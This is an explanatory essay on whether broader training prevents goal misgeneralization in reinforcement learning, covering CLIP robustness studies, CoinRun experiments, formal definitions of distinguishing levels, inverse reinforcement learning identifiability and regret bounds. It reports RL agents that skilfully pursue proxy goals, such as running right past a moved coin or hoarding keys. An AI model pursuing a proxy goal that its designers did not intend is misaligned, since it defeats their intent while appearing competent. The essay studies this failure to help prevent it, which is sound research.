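# Does broader training remove goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning?

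## How broad training produces robustness, and what goal misgeneralization is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated warehouse, and after each step it receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over one episode, often with later rewards counting slightly less. The designers try to choose a reward that expresses the goal they want the agent to pursue, called the intended goal.

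Researchers often study such agents in procedurally generated games and mazes. An algorithm turns a random seed into a level, which is one specific instance of the game or maze, such as a maze layout with the cheese in a particular position. Training can therefore use as many levels as needed. The training distribution is the range of levels the algorithm produces and how often it produces each kind.

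A trained agent will eventually meet a situation that its training did not include. It may then act clumsily, or it may skilfully pursue a goal its designers never wanted, even though the reward they wrote was correct. The second failure is called goal misgeneralization. Broader training is the standard way to reduce the first failure, so one might hope that it also prevents the second.

### Where the robustness of image models comes from

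The case for broad training rests on what could be called the coverage account, the idea that models stay accurate under new conditions mainly because their training data already include such conditions. The best evidence for it comes from image recognition, particularly from CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. Most earlier classifiers had learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. Their accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, while CLIP's fell by 6.

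Raw accuracy is a poor way to compare the two, because a model that does better on the original test usually does better on the altered one too. Researchers therefore fit a curve β through the ordinary ImageNet models, which predicts accuracy on the altered test from accuracy on the original, and credit a new model *f* only with what it adds:

ρ(*f*) = acc_altered(*f*) − β(acc_original(*f*))

This quantity is the model's effective robustness, and CLIP had a lot of it. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five possible causes of this robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language prompts at test time, and CLIP's contrastive loss, which trains the model to represent matching images and captions similarly and mismatched ones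 differently.

Earlier experiments had already ruled out training set size as the explanation, because removing training images at random lowers a model's accuracy without changing its effective robustness. To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model on the images and text, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two models had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP.

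They then ran the reverse experiment, keeping a broad set of images while removing nearly all the language. They pre-trained a network on about 15 million Flickr images without captions, then fine-tuned it on the roughly 11% whose captions contained the name of exactly one class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the altered tests. A CLIP model trained on the whole collection, including captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet. Prompts and contrastive losses contributed little or nothing, which left the training distribution as the main cause.

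It did not settle why the training distribution helps. Varied photographs might teach a network better features in general, or the web might contain many sketches and paintings like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) separated these two explanations. They built a classifier that distinguishes photographs from renditions (sketches, paintings, clip art) and ran it on about 200 million web images. At least 7.9% of the images, or some 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet.

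They trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million images that the classifier had labeled as photographs, and it scored 17.8% on cleaned-up rendition tests. When they replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, the score rose to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs barely changed (39.7% against 39.0%). At every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images, the photograph-only model was around 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests as a model trained on an equally large unfiltered set.

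So the result supports the coverage account and also narrows it. Tens of millions of varied photographs did not make up for the missing sketches. But a model trained on many photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A modest amount of the right kind of data seems to improve accuracy a lot when the rest of the training set is large and varied.

Architecture probably accounts for some of what remains. *CLIMP* (2026) describes image-text models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, that beat the best transformer baseline by an average of 2.0 points on five altered versions of ImageNet. On one of the five, they also beat a CLIP model trained on a dataset 167 times larger, which the paper presents as direct evidence that architecture can outweigh the scale of the data. This challenges Fang and colleagues less than it seems to, because they never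 credited scale, and 2 points is small compared with the 23 that Mayilvahanan and colleagues gained by changing which images were in the training set.

### More levels, better play

Reinforcement learning researchers long trained and tested agents in the same environments, usually without separate test levels, which hides any failure to generalize. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game designed to expose such failures. The agent starts at the far left of a side-scrolling level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the agent on contact. The only reward is a constant amount for collecting the coin. A level generator varies the number of sections, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles.

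Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth had an unlimited supply. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the same work, the ninth agent saw about two million levels, each of them once. The researchers then scored every agent on levels it had never seen, with no further learning, and repeated the whole experiment five times. They ran it with two networks, a small one with three convolutional layers and a deeper one taken from an earlier system, IMPALA. The scores below are out of 100.

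| Training levels | Small network: training levels | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both agents play those levels almost perfectly but fail about a third of the time on new ones. As the number of levels grows, memorising individual levels helps less, so the small network's training score drops while its score on new levels climbs, narrowing the gap between them. The deeper network closes most of its gap by 4,000 levels, when the small network still has a gap of about 12 points, so the gap also depends on the choice of network.

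The number of training levels needed to close the gap between training and test performance also depends on the game. In a maze task where the agent sees only a 9-by-9 patch of cells around itself, Cobbe and colleagues still found a gap of about 12 points with 16,000 training mazes. The gap disappeared only at around 128,000.

Generating many levels helps only if they include the relevant kinds. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal using a laser scanner. Four map generators produced scattered obstacles, mazes, irregular passages and tile-based layouts such as warehouses. Each policy was trained for 100 million steps, with new maps every million steps.

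The policy trained only on scattered obstacles succeeded on 99.5% of new maps of that kind but on only 3.3% of mazes, where it drove straight at the goal and hit a wall 96.7% of the time. A policy trained on all four generators averaged 91.5% success. It slightly outperformed the policy trained only on mazes in the mazes themselves (76.7% against 75.1%), although only a quarter of its training episodes were in mazes. Every policy trained for the same number of steps, so the gain came from the mixture of generators.

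Even after training on the mixture, the combined policy struggled in mazes. Most of its failures there were timeouts. Jestel and colleagues attribute these to the network, which reacts to its surroundings and cannot plan a long detour. In a follow-up comparison, they gave the network directions from a route planner, and success on mazes rose from 70.3% to 98.8%, which suggests that it needed help with planning more than it needed more training maps.

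None of these experiments could have revealed a wrong goal. The robot receives the direction and distance of its goal as an input, so it is unlikely to be confused about where it should go. An agent could more easily learn the wrong goal in CoinRun, but Cobbe and colleagues drew the test levels from the same generator as the training levels, and the coin is at the far right in all of them. A score of 98.3 on new levels is therefore equally consistent with an agent that pursues coins and one that runs to the right-hand end and picks up the coin only because it is there.

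### The coin that never moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels, about six times the largest fixed set that Cobbe and colleagues used. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. Platforms, enemies and obstacles differed from level to level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random reachable spot to test whether the agents had learned to seek the coin or to head for the right-hand end.

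The agent dodged the enemies, cleared the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin on the way. This behaviour recurred across separate training runs.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the baseline was the calculated rate at which such an agent would miss it. The trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that, so it did not ignore the coin completely, but it was far from seeking it.

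The agent was trained with an actor-critic method, in which an actor picks the actions and a critic estimates how much return to expect from the current situation. Across 950 game images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin usually lay in training, so an agent that consistently followed it would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. "Go right" therefore describes the actor better than "go to the wall", which is closer to what the critic had learned. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but the actor and critic had learned two different wrong goals, and it took a purpose-built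 test to tell them apart.

A goal of this kind is a proxy goal, one that leads to the same or nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but to different behaviour elsewhere. Heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favour learning to seek the coin. The result depended instead on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Going right seems to have been easier to learn.

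### Telling it apart from other failures

Langosco and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimise some reward R′ other than the intended R. The part that needs pinning down is "act capably". For this they borrow a distinction between agents, which pursue goals, and devices, which merely map inputs to outputs. Take a trajectory τ, the record of what the policy did. One can ask how probable τ is if something goal-directed produced it, averaging over the goals it might have had:

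p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here η(R) is the prior weight on each possible reward function R, and p_dev(τ) is a matching sum over simple input-output rules. The policy misgeneralizes its goal if the reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that simulated paths leading efficiently to the goal's former location came from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for paths imitating a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random whenever it was off that route. They concede that the method is impractical for much larger environments, because the sums become intractable and nobody knows a sensible prior over goals. In CoinRun, they counted outcomes instead.

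The wandering policy is an example of capability failure, where the agent acts incompetently under new conditions. In CoinRun, such an agent dies or gets stuck. The robot that had never seen a maze and drove into the walls is another example, because it was heading for the right place but could not get there. A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one that causes accidents, because it can use all its skill to bring about states that nobody wanted.

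A wrongly specified reward is another separate fault, and the agent's score distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization. If the designers of CoinRun had mistakenly rewarded the agent for touching the right-hand wall, it would also run past a moved coin, but it would collect full reward for doing so, and the fix would be to rewrite the reward. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained got no reward when it ran past the coin. Its reward function was correct, but the levels where running past the coin went unrewarded never came up in training.

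On the training levels, rewarding the agent for reaching the coin or for reaching the wall would have produced almost exactly the same experience. Writing the reward carefully cannot help an agent if the correct reward and the careless one never differ on the levels it trains on.

Langosco and colleagues list two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. A proxy must track the intended goal in training and diverge from it later. The training environment must also be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, since an agent trained on too few levels tends to memorise sequences of actions and fail on new levels. The variety that closed the gap in the CoinRun table therefore also makes an agent capable enough to pursue a wrong goal well, so breadth alone may not prevent goal misgeneralization.

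The work of Langosco and colleagues could support two quite different conclusions. One is that their agent's training lacked the right kind of variety. Its 100,000 levels varied everything except the position of the coin, much as the 57 million photographs varied everything except whether the picture was a photograph. Langosco and colleagues write that "diversity of a different sort is needed", and they report far less goal misgeneralization in agents trained with some of the coins moved. If that generalises, the coverage account extends to goals, and the remaining practical problem is to find out which variation is missing.

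The more pessimistic view starts from underspecification, meaning that a network can learn many patterns that explain its training data equally well. Its proponents argue that where the data leave the goal open, misgeneralization is unavoidable unless the network's inductive biases happen to match what the designers wanted. Moving the coin separates the goal of reaching the coin from that of reaching the right-hand end, but it doesn't separate collecting the coin from ending the episode, because the two still happen together on every level the agent completes. On this view, each addition to the training set removes one ambiguity, but the agent's goal still depends on others that nobody thought to vary. Some critics add that goals differ from perceptual features in ways that make certain ambiguities impossible to remove by adding levels. The dispute is over whether the ambiguities that would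 matter in deployment are few enough, and visible enough in advance, for a training set to remove them all.

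## Working out which goals the training levels can tell apart

Designers who want to know whether a training set could have caught the CoinRun failure need a list of rival goals that an agent might learn instead of the intended one. For each rival, they look for training levels where pursuing it would reduce the agent's reward. Going right did not reduce the reward in any of the 100,000 CoinRun levels, so training did not rule out that goal. The list will miss goals that nobody thought of, but even a tiny example shows how many goals a set of levels can fail to rule out.

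### A corridor with three goals

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 3 of a five-cell corridor, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It has exactly two moves, so it can reach either end but not both. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. The designers list two other goals the agent might learn, which are reaching the right end and reaching something yellow. Some levels also contain a yellow decoy that gives no reward. The table shows which direction the agent should move under each goal.

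| Level | Contents | Reach the coin | Reach the right end | Reach something yellow | Rivals that lose reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yellow coin in cell 5 | Right | Right | Right | None |
| Moved coin | Yellow coin in cell 1 | Left | Right | Left | Right end |
| Decoy | Red coin in cell 5, yellow decoy in cell 1 | Right | Right | Left | Yellow |
| Moved coin and decoy | Red coin in cell 1, yellow decoy in cell 5 | Left | Right | Right | Both |

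An agent trained only on the standard level earns full reward whichever of the three goals it has learned, and more training on that level doesn't change this. Adding the moved-coin level rules out the goal of reaching the right end, because an agent that goes there scores 0 whenever the coin is on the left. It doesn't rule out the goal of seeking yellow things, because the moved coin is still yellow and an agent with that goal still collects it every time. Adding the decoy level instead would have ruled out seeking yellow things but not heading right.

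The last level penalises both rival goals, but training on it alone would not rule out two others. The coin would always be red and on the left, so "reach something red" and "reach the left end" would both earn full reward.

The gap looks wider if one counts behaviours instead of goals. An agent that goes left or right on each of four levels can behave in 16 ways. Eight of these earn full reward on the standard level, and four of those also earn it on the moved-coin level. Only two of the four match a goal on the list (the coin and something yellow). The other two, always going right when a decoy is present and always going left when one is, are behaviours a designer would be unlikely to list. Training on all four levels rules out everything except the coin-seeking behaviour, but it doesn't determine what the agent would do in a corridor of six cells or with a blue coin.

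### When a level distinguishes two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a formal version of the check in the table's last column. Write θ for a level, π for a policy, and V_intended(π; θ) and V_proxy(π; θ) for the return that the policy can expect in that level when the intended goal or the proxy goal does the scoring. A level is non-distinguishing if

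argmax_π V_proxy(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V_intended(π; θ)

In words, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Training in such a level never gives the agent a reason to stop pursuing the proxy. A level is C-distinguishing, for some constant C ≥ 0, if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible intended return by more than C:

argmax_π V_proxy(π; θ) ⊄ {π : V_intended(π; θ) ≥ max_π′ V_intended(π′; θ) − C}

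In the moved-coin level, an agent that goes to the right end gets 0 out of a possible 1, so the level is C-distinguishing for every C below 1.

Whether a level is distinguishing depends on which goal is intended and which is the proxy. Suppose a corridor has a coin at each end. If the designers want the agent to collect a coin and the proxy is reaching the right end, the level is non-distinguishing, since going right is best for the proxy and also collects a coin. If the two goals are swapped, the same level becomes distinguishing, because an agent seeking coins may go left. It may also go right and lose no reward, which is why the full term in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' paper is "possibly distinguishing".

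The constant C matters because pursuing some proxies reduces training reward only slightly. Langosco and colleagues built a maze game in which the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys. An agent that valued keys for their own sake would lose little reward there, because it needed every key anyway and would at worst open some chests a few steps late. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. With C = 0 every level falls into one class or the other, but with a larger C some fall into neither, because pursuing the proxy there reduces reward by too little to count.

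Whether a level separates two goals also depends on what the agent can see. The basic definitions let the policy depend on the whole level, so an agent in cell 3 can in effect see the entire corridor. If it saw only the neighbouring cells, it could not know where the coin was, and a coin-seeker that guessed the wrong direction would score as badly on the moved-coin level as an agent heading for the right end.

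### Why ambiguous training can produce the wrong goal

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, encountered the same problem while studying how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. Their definitions apply to the whole set S of conditions available for training, each of which may be as narrow as a single level. Training is ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective U′ if the two have exactly the same optimal policies under every condition in S. U′ substantially diverges from U if, under some condition, in training or not, every policy that is optimal for U′ does very badly by U.

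Friedl and colleagues then say that an agent's goal misgeneralizes if the agent is optimal for U throughout training but, under new conditions, is optimal for some other objective and scores very badly on U. This is stricter than the definition Langosco and colleagues use, which requires low reward and behaviour that looks goal-directed, but not optimality for any objective. Hardly any trained network is exactly optimal, so the stricter definition is better for proofs than for diagnosing real agents.

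Their Lemma 1 concerns a training procedure that may output any agent optimal for U on the training conditions. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent U′, the procedure may output an agent whose goal misgeneralizes.

The corridor shows why this holds. Suppose the training levels are the standard and moved-coin levels, and an agent goes flawlessly to yellow things in every possible level, including unseen ones. Its behaviour is also optimal for reaching coins on both training levels, so it is one of the agents that the procedure may output. In the decoy level, however, it walks away from the coin. The general proof takes an agent that pursues U′ perfectly everywhere. Ambiguity makes this agent optimal for U in training, and divergence means there is a condition where it fails at U. The proof only requires that whatever is best for U′ is also best for U during training,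 so it also works if every training level is non-distinguishing in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' sense.

The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that the training procedure may output *any* agent that is optimal in training. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The proof adds that the agents the reward cannot rule out always include a competent one with the wrong goal. It does not show how often training will produce that agent.

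Training favours some of the goals that fit the levels over others. In CoinRun, it produced agents that went right in run after run. A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues resembles the corridor with a moved coin. They trained an agent in mazes to reach a yellow diagonal line, which they placed at random so that the agent could not succeed by going to a fixed position. Then they offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line lay in its way. The training levels had ruled out position as the goal but had not separated colour from shape. Whether the agent was wrong depends on whether the designers cared about yellow or about lines, and a reward for reaching yellow lines does not settle that.

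Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same kind of choice on a larger scale. They trained agents in small generated mazes to reach an object of fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross, and then had them choose between pairs of objects. Nothing in the training reward bears on that choice. For each agent, they fitted one score per object to three quarters of the pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, so the agents had acquired fairly consistent preferences.

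The premise of Lemma 1 is therefore most plausible as a claim about what developers know, not about how training behaves. A training algorithm biased towards coins over yellow things could produce the right agent even from levels that don't distinguish the two. The result would then depend on the algorithm's bias, which developers would need some way to know about in advance.

Removing the ambiguity in principle may not be enough either. One decoy level among a million standard ones violates Friedl and colleagues' condition, but an agent that fails on that level still earns almost all the available reward, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum can leave the agent unchanged. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result of this kind for rare distinguishing levels.

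### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field, have studied the same ambiguity for longer. In their setting, an observer watches an expert act and tries to infer the reward the expert is pursuing. The observer might be a psychologist watching a mouse in a maze, or an engineer who wants a car to drive as a good driver would. The inference is difficult because many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

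Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an older theorem by Ng and Russell. Let R list the reward for each state, let P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy and under a fixed action a, and let γ be the discount on later rewards. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

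(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state to an expert who keeps following the policy. The inequality requires that no single change of action would lead to better states on average. Each inequality is linear in R, so the rewards that fit the behaviour form a region with flat sides. Watching the same expert in a second environment gives a second region, and the true reward must lie where the two overlap.

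Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why the region never shrinks to a point. One, which they call representational unidentifiability, is that multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no choice in any environment. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same motive in different units. A constant reward also can't be ruled out, because it makes all behaviour optimal and so fits anything the expert does. Observation can't remove these ambiguities, but apart from the constant reward they make no difference to behaviour.

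Experimental unidentifiability is the ambiguity that matters in practice, because the rewards it leaves ambiguous lead to different behaviour in some environments. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also value a square y a little and pass through y when that adds no steps. An observer can find out which is true by rearranging the walls. With one layout, the observer learns that y has value, and with another, that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

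If the observer can build any environment on a fixed set of states, a few experiments are enough. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent stay or switch within each pair, which halves the candidates for the best state each time. The same procedure finds the worst state. For every other state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds by binary search. The number of environments grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and accuracy ε, and is about 27 for 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01.

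Amin and Singh call that much control unrealistic, since no one can rebuild a maze so that one step takes a mouse from the bottom corner to the top. They also studied an observer who could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards of up to 10. The best guess from any single maze still had an error of more than 5 at its worst square. For this observer, they prove that repeatedly picking the maze that should shrink the consistent region most takes at most a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

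Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, get by with two environments, by assuming an expert who is noisy in a regular way. This expert tries every action now and then, and chooses better actions more often, with a parameter λ that sets the amount of noise. In a single environment with transition probabilities T, the rewards that produce a given policy π are exactly those of the form

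f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

for any function v whatsoever. Here v(s) is the value of being in state s, and the observer can choose it freely. A corridor with five cells and two actions has ten rewards to determine, one for each action in each cell. The policy supplies only five independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each cell must add up to 1, and five remain free. What the observer cannot tell from one environment is whether the expert likes an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads.

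A second environment separates these two explanations if its actions lead to sufficiently different places. The formal condition, which Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing, is that the equation

w(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for all states and actions only if w or w̃ is constant, where the tilde marks the second environment's discount and transitions. The reward is then fixed up to an added constant. The noise does much of the work. An expert who always picks the best action reveals only which action is better, whereas the frequencies of a noisy expert's choices also reveal by how much. Cao and colleagues warn that the inference becomes unstable when the two environments are nearly alike, because small errors in the estimated policy then turn into large errors in the reward.

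Later work studies how well an inferred reward transfers to new environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a reward as ε-transferable to a set of environments if an agent that optimises it gets within ε of the best possible true return in each of them. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which environments to watch the expert in, since demonstrations are hard to collect. Their method cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment where it can still learn the most. In their experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods.

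Their analysis also shows that some changes to the reward leave the expert's behaviour in a given environment unchanged, so no number of demonstrations there can reveal them. These changes come from potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, and from changing the reward in states the expert can never reach.

### What carries over when the designer knows the reward

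An agent's designer writes the reward and can calculate it in any level, but doesn't know what goal the trained network pursues. An agent that earns full reward on the training levels behaves there just as an expert in the intended goal would. It may therefore have learned any goal that an observer could not rule out by watching that expert.

The idea of overlapping regions also applies here. Each kind of level rules out some goals, and the agent could have any goal that remains. Adding more levels of a kind already in the training set rules out no others. Differences in units don't matter either, because an agent that values coins at 10 acts exactly like one that values them at 1.

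The finding that two environments suffice does not carry over easily to CoinRun, because Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the expert's policy in every state. The problem there lay in states that training never reached, where the agent stood at the right-hand end with the coin behind it. Villin and colleagues describe this as unreachable-state ambiguity. Changing the strength of gravity would alter how the game behaves, but it would never produce such a state as long as the coin stayed at the end. Two well-chosen levels may separate two particular goals, as in the corridor, but no theorem guarantees that two will separate all goals.

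The theorems also assume that the agent is optimising some reward of a known form. Villin and colleagues, for instance, take the reward to be a weighted sum of features that the observer already has. A neural network need not contain such a reward. The actor and critic in CoinRun had learned different proxies, and an agent in the corridor could have learned to go right whenever a decoy appears. So a proof that only one reward fits the training levels would not show that the network pursues it.

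Designers do have some advantages over an observer. They can choose the levels, and they need no expert demonstrations because the reward corrects the agent. They also don't have to identify the agent's goal exactly. By analogy with ε-transferability, it is enough that pursuing any goal the agent could have learned works nearly as well as pursuing the intended one wherever the agent will be used. If every coin in deployment is yellow and nothing else is, a yellow-seeking agent is harmless, and the designers don't need to rule out that goal. But they can only decide this if they know what deployment will contain.

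Designers also need a reward that is correct in the levels that distinguish the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume such a reward and acknowledge that reward functions may go wrong in such unusual cases. If the designers' program recognised coins by their colour, it would reward the agent for touching the yellow decoy, so the level would reinforce yellow-seeking instead of penalising it.

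## Choosing how many levels should tell the goals apart

A designer who has found levels that distinguish the intended goal from a rival goal still has to decide how many of them to include. Standard training raises the agent's average return, and pursuing the wrong goal barely lowers that average if only a few of these levels are included. The usual method, domain randomization, draws every training level from one fixed random distribution, so the share of distinguishing levels in that distribution determines how much reward the agent loses by pursuing the wrong goal.

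### What a small average regret guarantees

Regret is the shortfall of a policy's expected return from the best return possible in a level. In the notation of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, with V for the return under the intended goal,

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Suppose the designers scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so that regret does too. A share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and training has brought average regret down to ε or less. Write G_dist for the agent's average regret on the distinguishing levels and G_other for its average regret on the rest. Then

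α · G_dist + (1 − α) · G_other ≤ ε

Regret is never negative, so the inequality still holds without its second term, and dividing by α gives

G_dist ≤ ε / α

This bound follows directly from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definitions, though they do not state it. It covers the worst case, in which the agent makes all its remaining mistakes on the distinguishing levels.

For example, in the corridor from the previous section, most levels have the coin at the right end. A share α have it at the left end, where an agent that always goes right earns 0 instead of 1. The table uses ε = 0.01, which means the agent earns 99% of the available reward on average.

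| Share of moved-coin levels (α) | Highest possible regret on those levels (ε/α) | Average training regret of an agent that always goes right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 10, which is no limit | 0.001 |

If 10% of the levels have a moved coin, the agent can fail on at most one in ten of those levels. If 2% do, it could fail on half of them. If 0.1% do, the formula gives 10, but regret cannot exceed 1, so the agent might fail on every moved-coin level and still earn 99% of the reward.

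Designers can also use the bound to choose α. To keep regret on the distinguishing levels below 0.05 when the average regret ε is 0.01, they would need a share of 0.2. If more training cut ε to 0.001, a share of 0.02 would be enough.

The guarantee carries over to deployment only if deployment draws its distinguishing levels the way training did, though they can make up a larger share of deployment levels. If that share is β, with β at least α, average regret in deployment is at most βε/α, by the same reasoning. With α = 0.02, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.05.

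The mix within the distinguishing levels has to stay the same from training to deployment, though. Suppose the designers of a larger game spread the moved coins evenly over 100 positions and set α to 0.1, so that each position accounts for a thousandth of training. An agent that ignores the coin in ten of those positions has an average regret of 0.01 and just meets the bound. If deployment uses only those ten positions, the agent fails every time. There is no bound for positions that never came up in training.

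Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested mouse agents on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with certain methods had "blind spots", cheese positions where they did badly.

The share α is also specific to each rival goal. In a corridor where a tenth of the levels have a moved yellow coin and none has a decoy, α is 0.1 for heading right and 0 for seeking yellow things. Even reducing ε to zero there would not protect against an agent that seeks yellow things.

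An agent that cannot see the whole level may be unable to reach a small ε. If the agent in the corridor sees only the neighbouring cells and 10% of the coins are on the left, its best policy is to always go right. Its average regret is 0.1, the same as α, so the bound equals 1 and guarantees nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible regret.

Designers must also know the best possible return in each level to measure ε. In one of the mouse tasks, about 18% of the ordinary mazes had cheese that no path reached. A perfect agent would earn nothing in those mazes but have zero regret. The tasks were small enough for Abdel Sadek and colleagues to compute the best return exactly from shortest paths through the maze. Without this calculation, a designer who sees an 80% score cannot easily tell how much of the missing 20% is regret.

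### When pursuing the proxy is close enough to optimal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat training as a process that may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. By their Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal as well as possible in deployment and falls short of the best intended return there by more than βC. Here β is again the share of distinguishing levels in deployment, and C is the loss of intended return a level must allow to count as distinguishing.

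The proof constructs such a policy, which does what is best for the proxy in every level. In the distinguishing levels it picks a proxy-optimal behaviour that loses more than C of the intended return. On all other levels, whatever is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, so the policy loses nothing. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, and its average loss in training is at most α. Since α is no more than ε, training may stop there. In deployment the policy loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

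The last row of the corridor table is such a case. An agent that always goes right loses 0.001 of the average return, which is within the 0.01 loss allowed in training. If every coin in deployment is on the left, that agent scores 0.

The bound tightens gradually as α rises, so raising α just above ε does not make the agent safe. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.011, the bound still allows a regret of 0.91 on the distinguishing levels, so an agent could go the wrong way in nine out of ten of them.

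Many proxies also lose only part of the reward. If pursuing the proxy loses an average of L on each distinguishing level, an agent that always pursues it has an average regret of αL, which stays within ε as long as α ≤ ε/L. In the keys-and-chests maze, with a discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step detour to gather spare keys reduces the value of the next chest by only about 5%, provided the episode doesn't run out first. With L = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that habit could survive training in which it lowers the return on a fifth of the levels.

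Theorem 1 shows only that a wrong goal is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they do not model inductive bias, so experiments are needed to estimate how often training will produce a policy with such a goal.

### Varying how often and how far the goal moves

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how many training levels had a randomly placed coin. They then tested each agent on levels that all had randomly placed coins and measured how often the agent missed the coin and reached the end. They compared this rate with the same baseline as before, the miss rate of an agent that cannot see the coin, and counted capability failures separately.

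In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to run past it, and moving it more often helped further. If these runs used the researchers' standard 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000. The researchers tested no smaller share except zero, so a smaller one may be enough.

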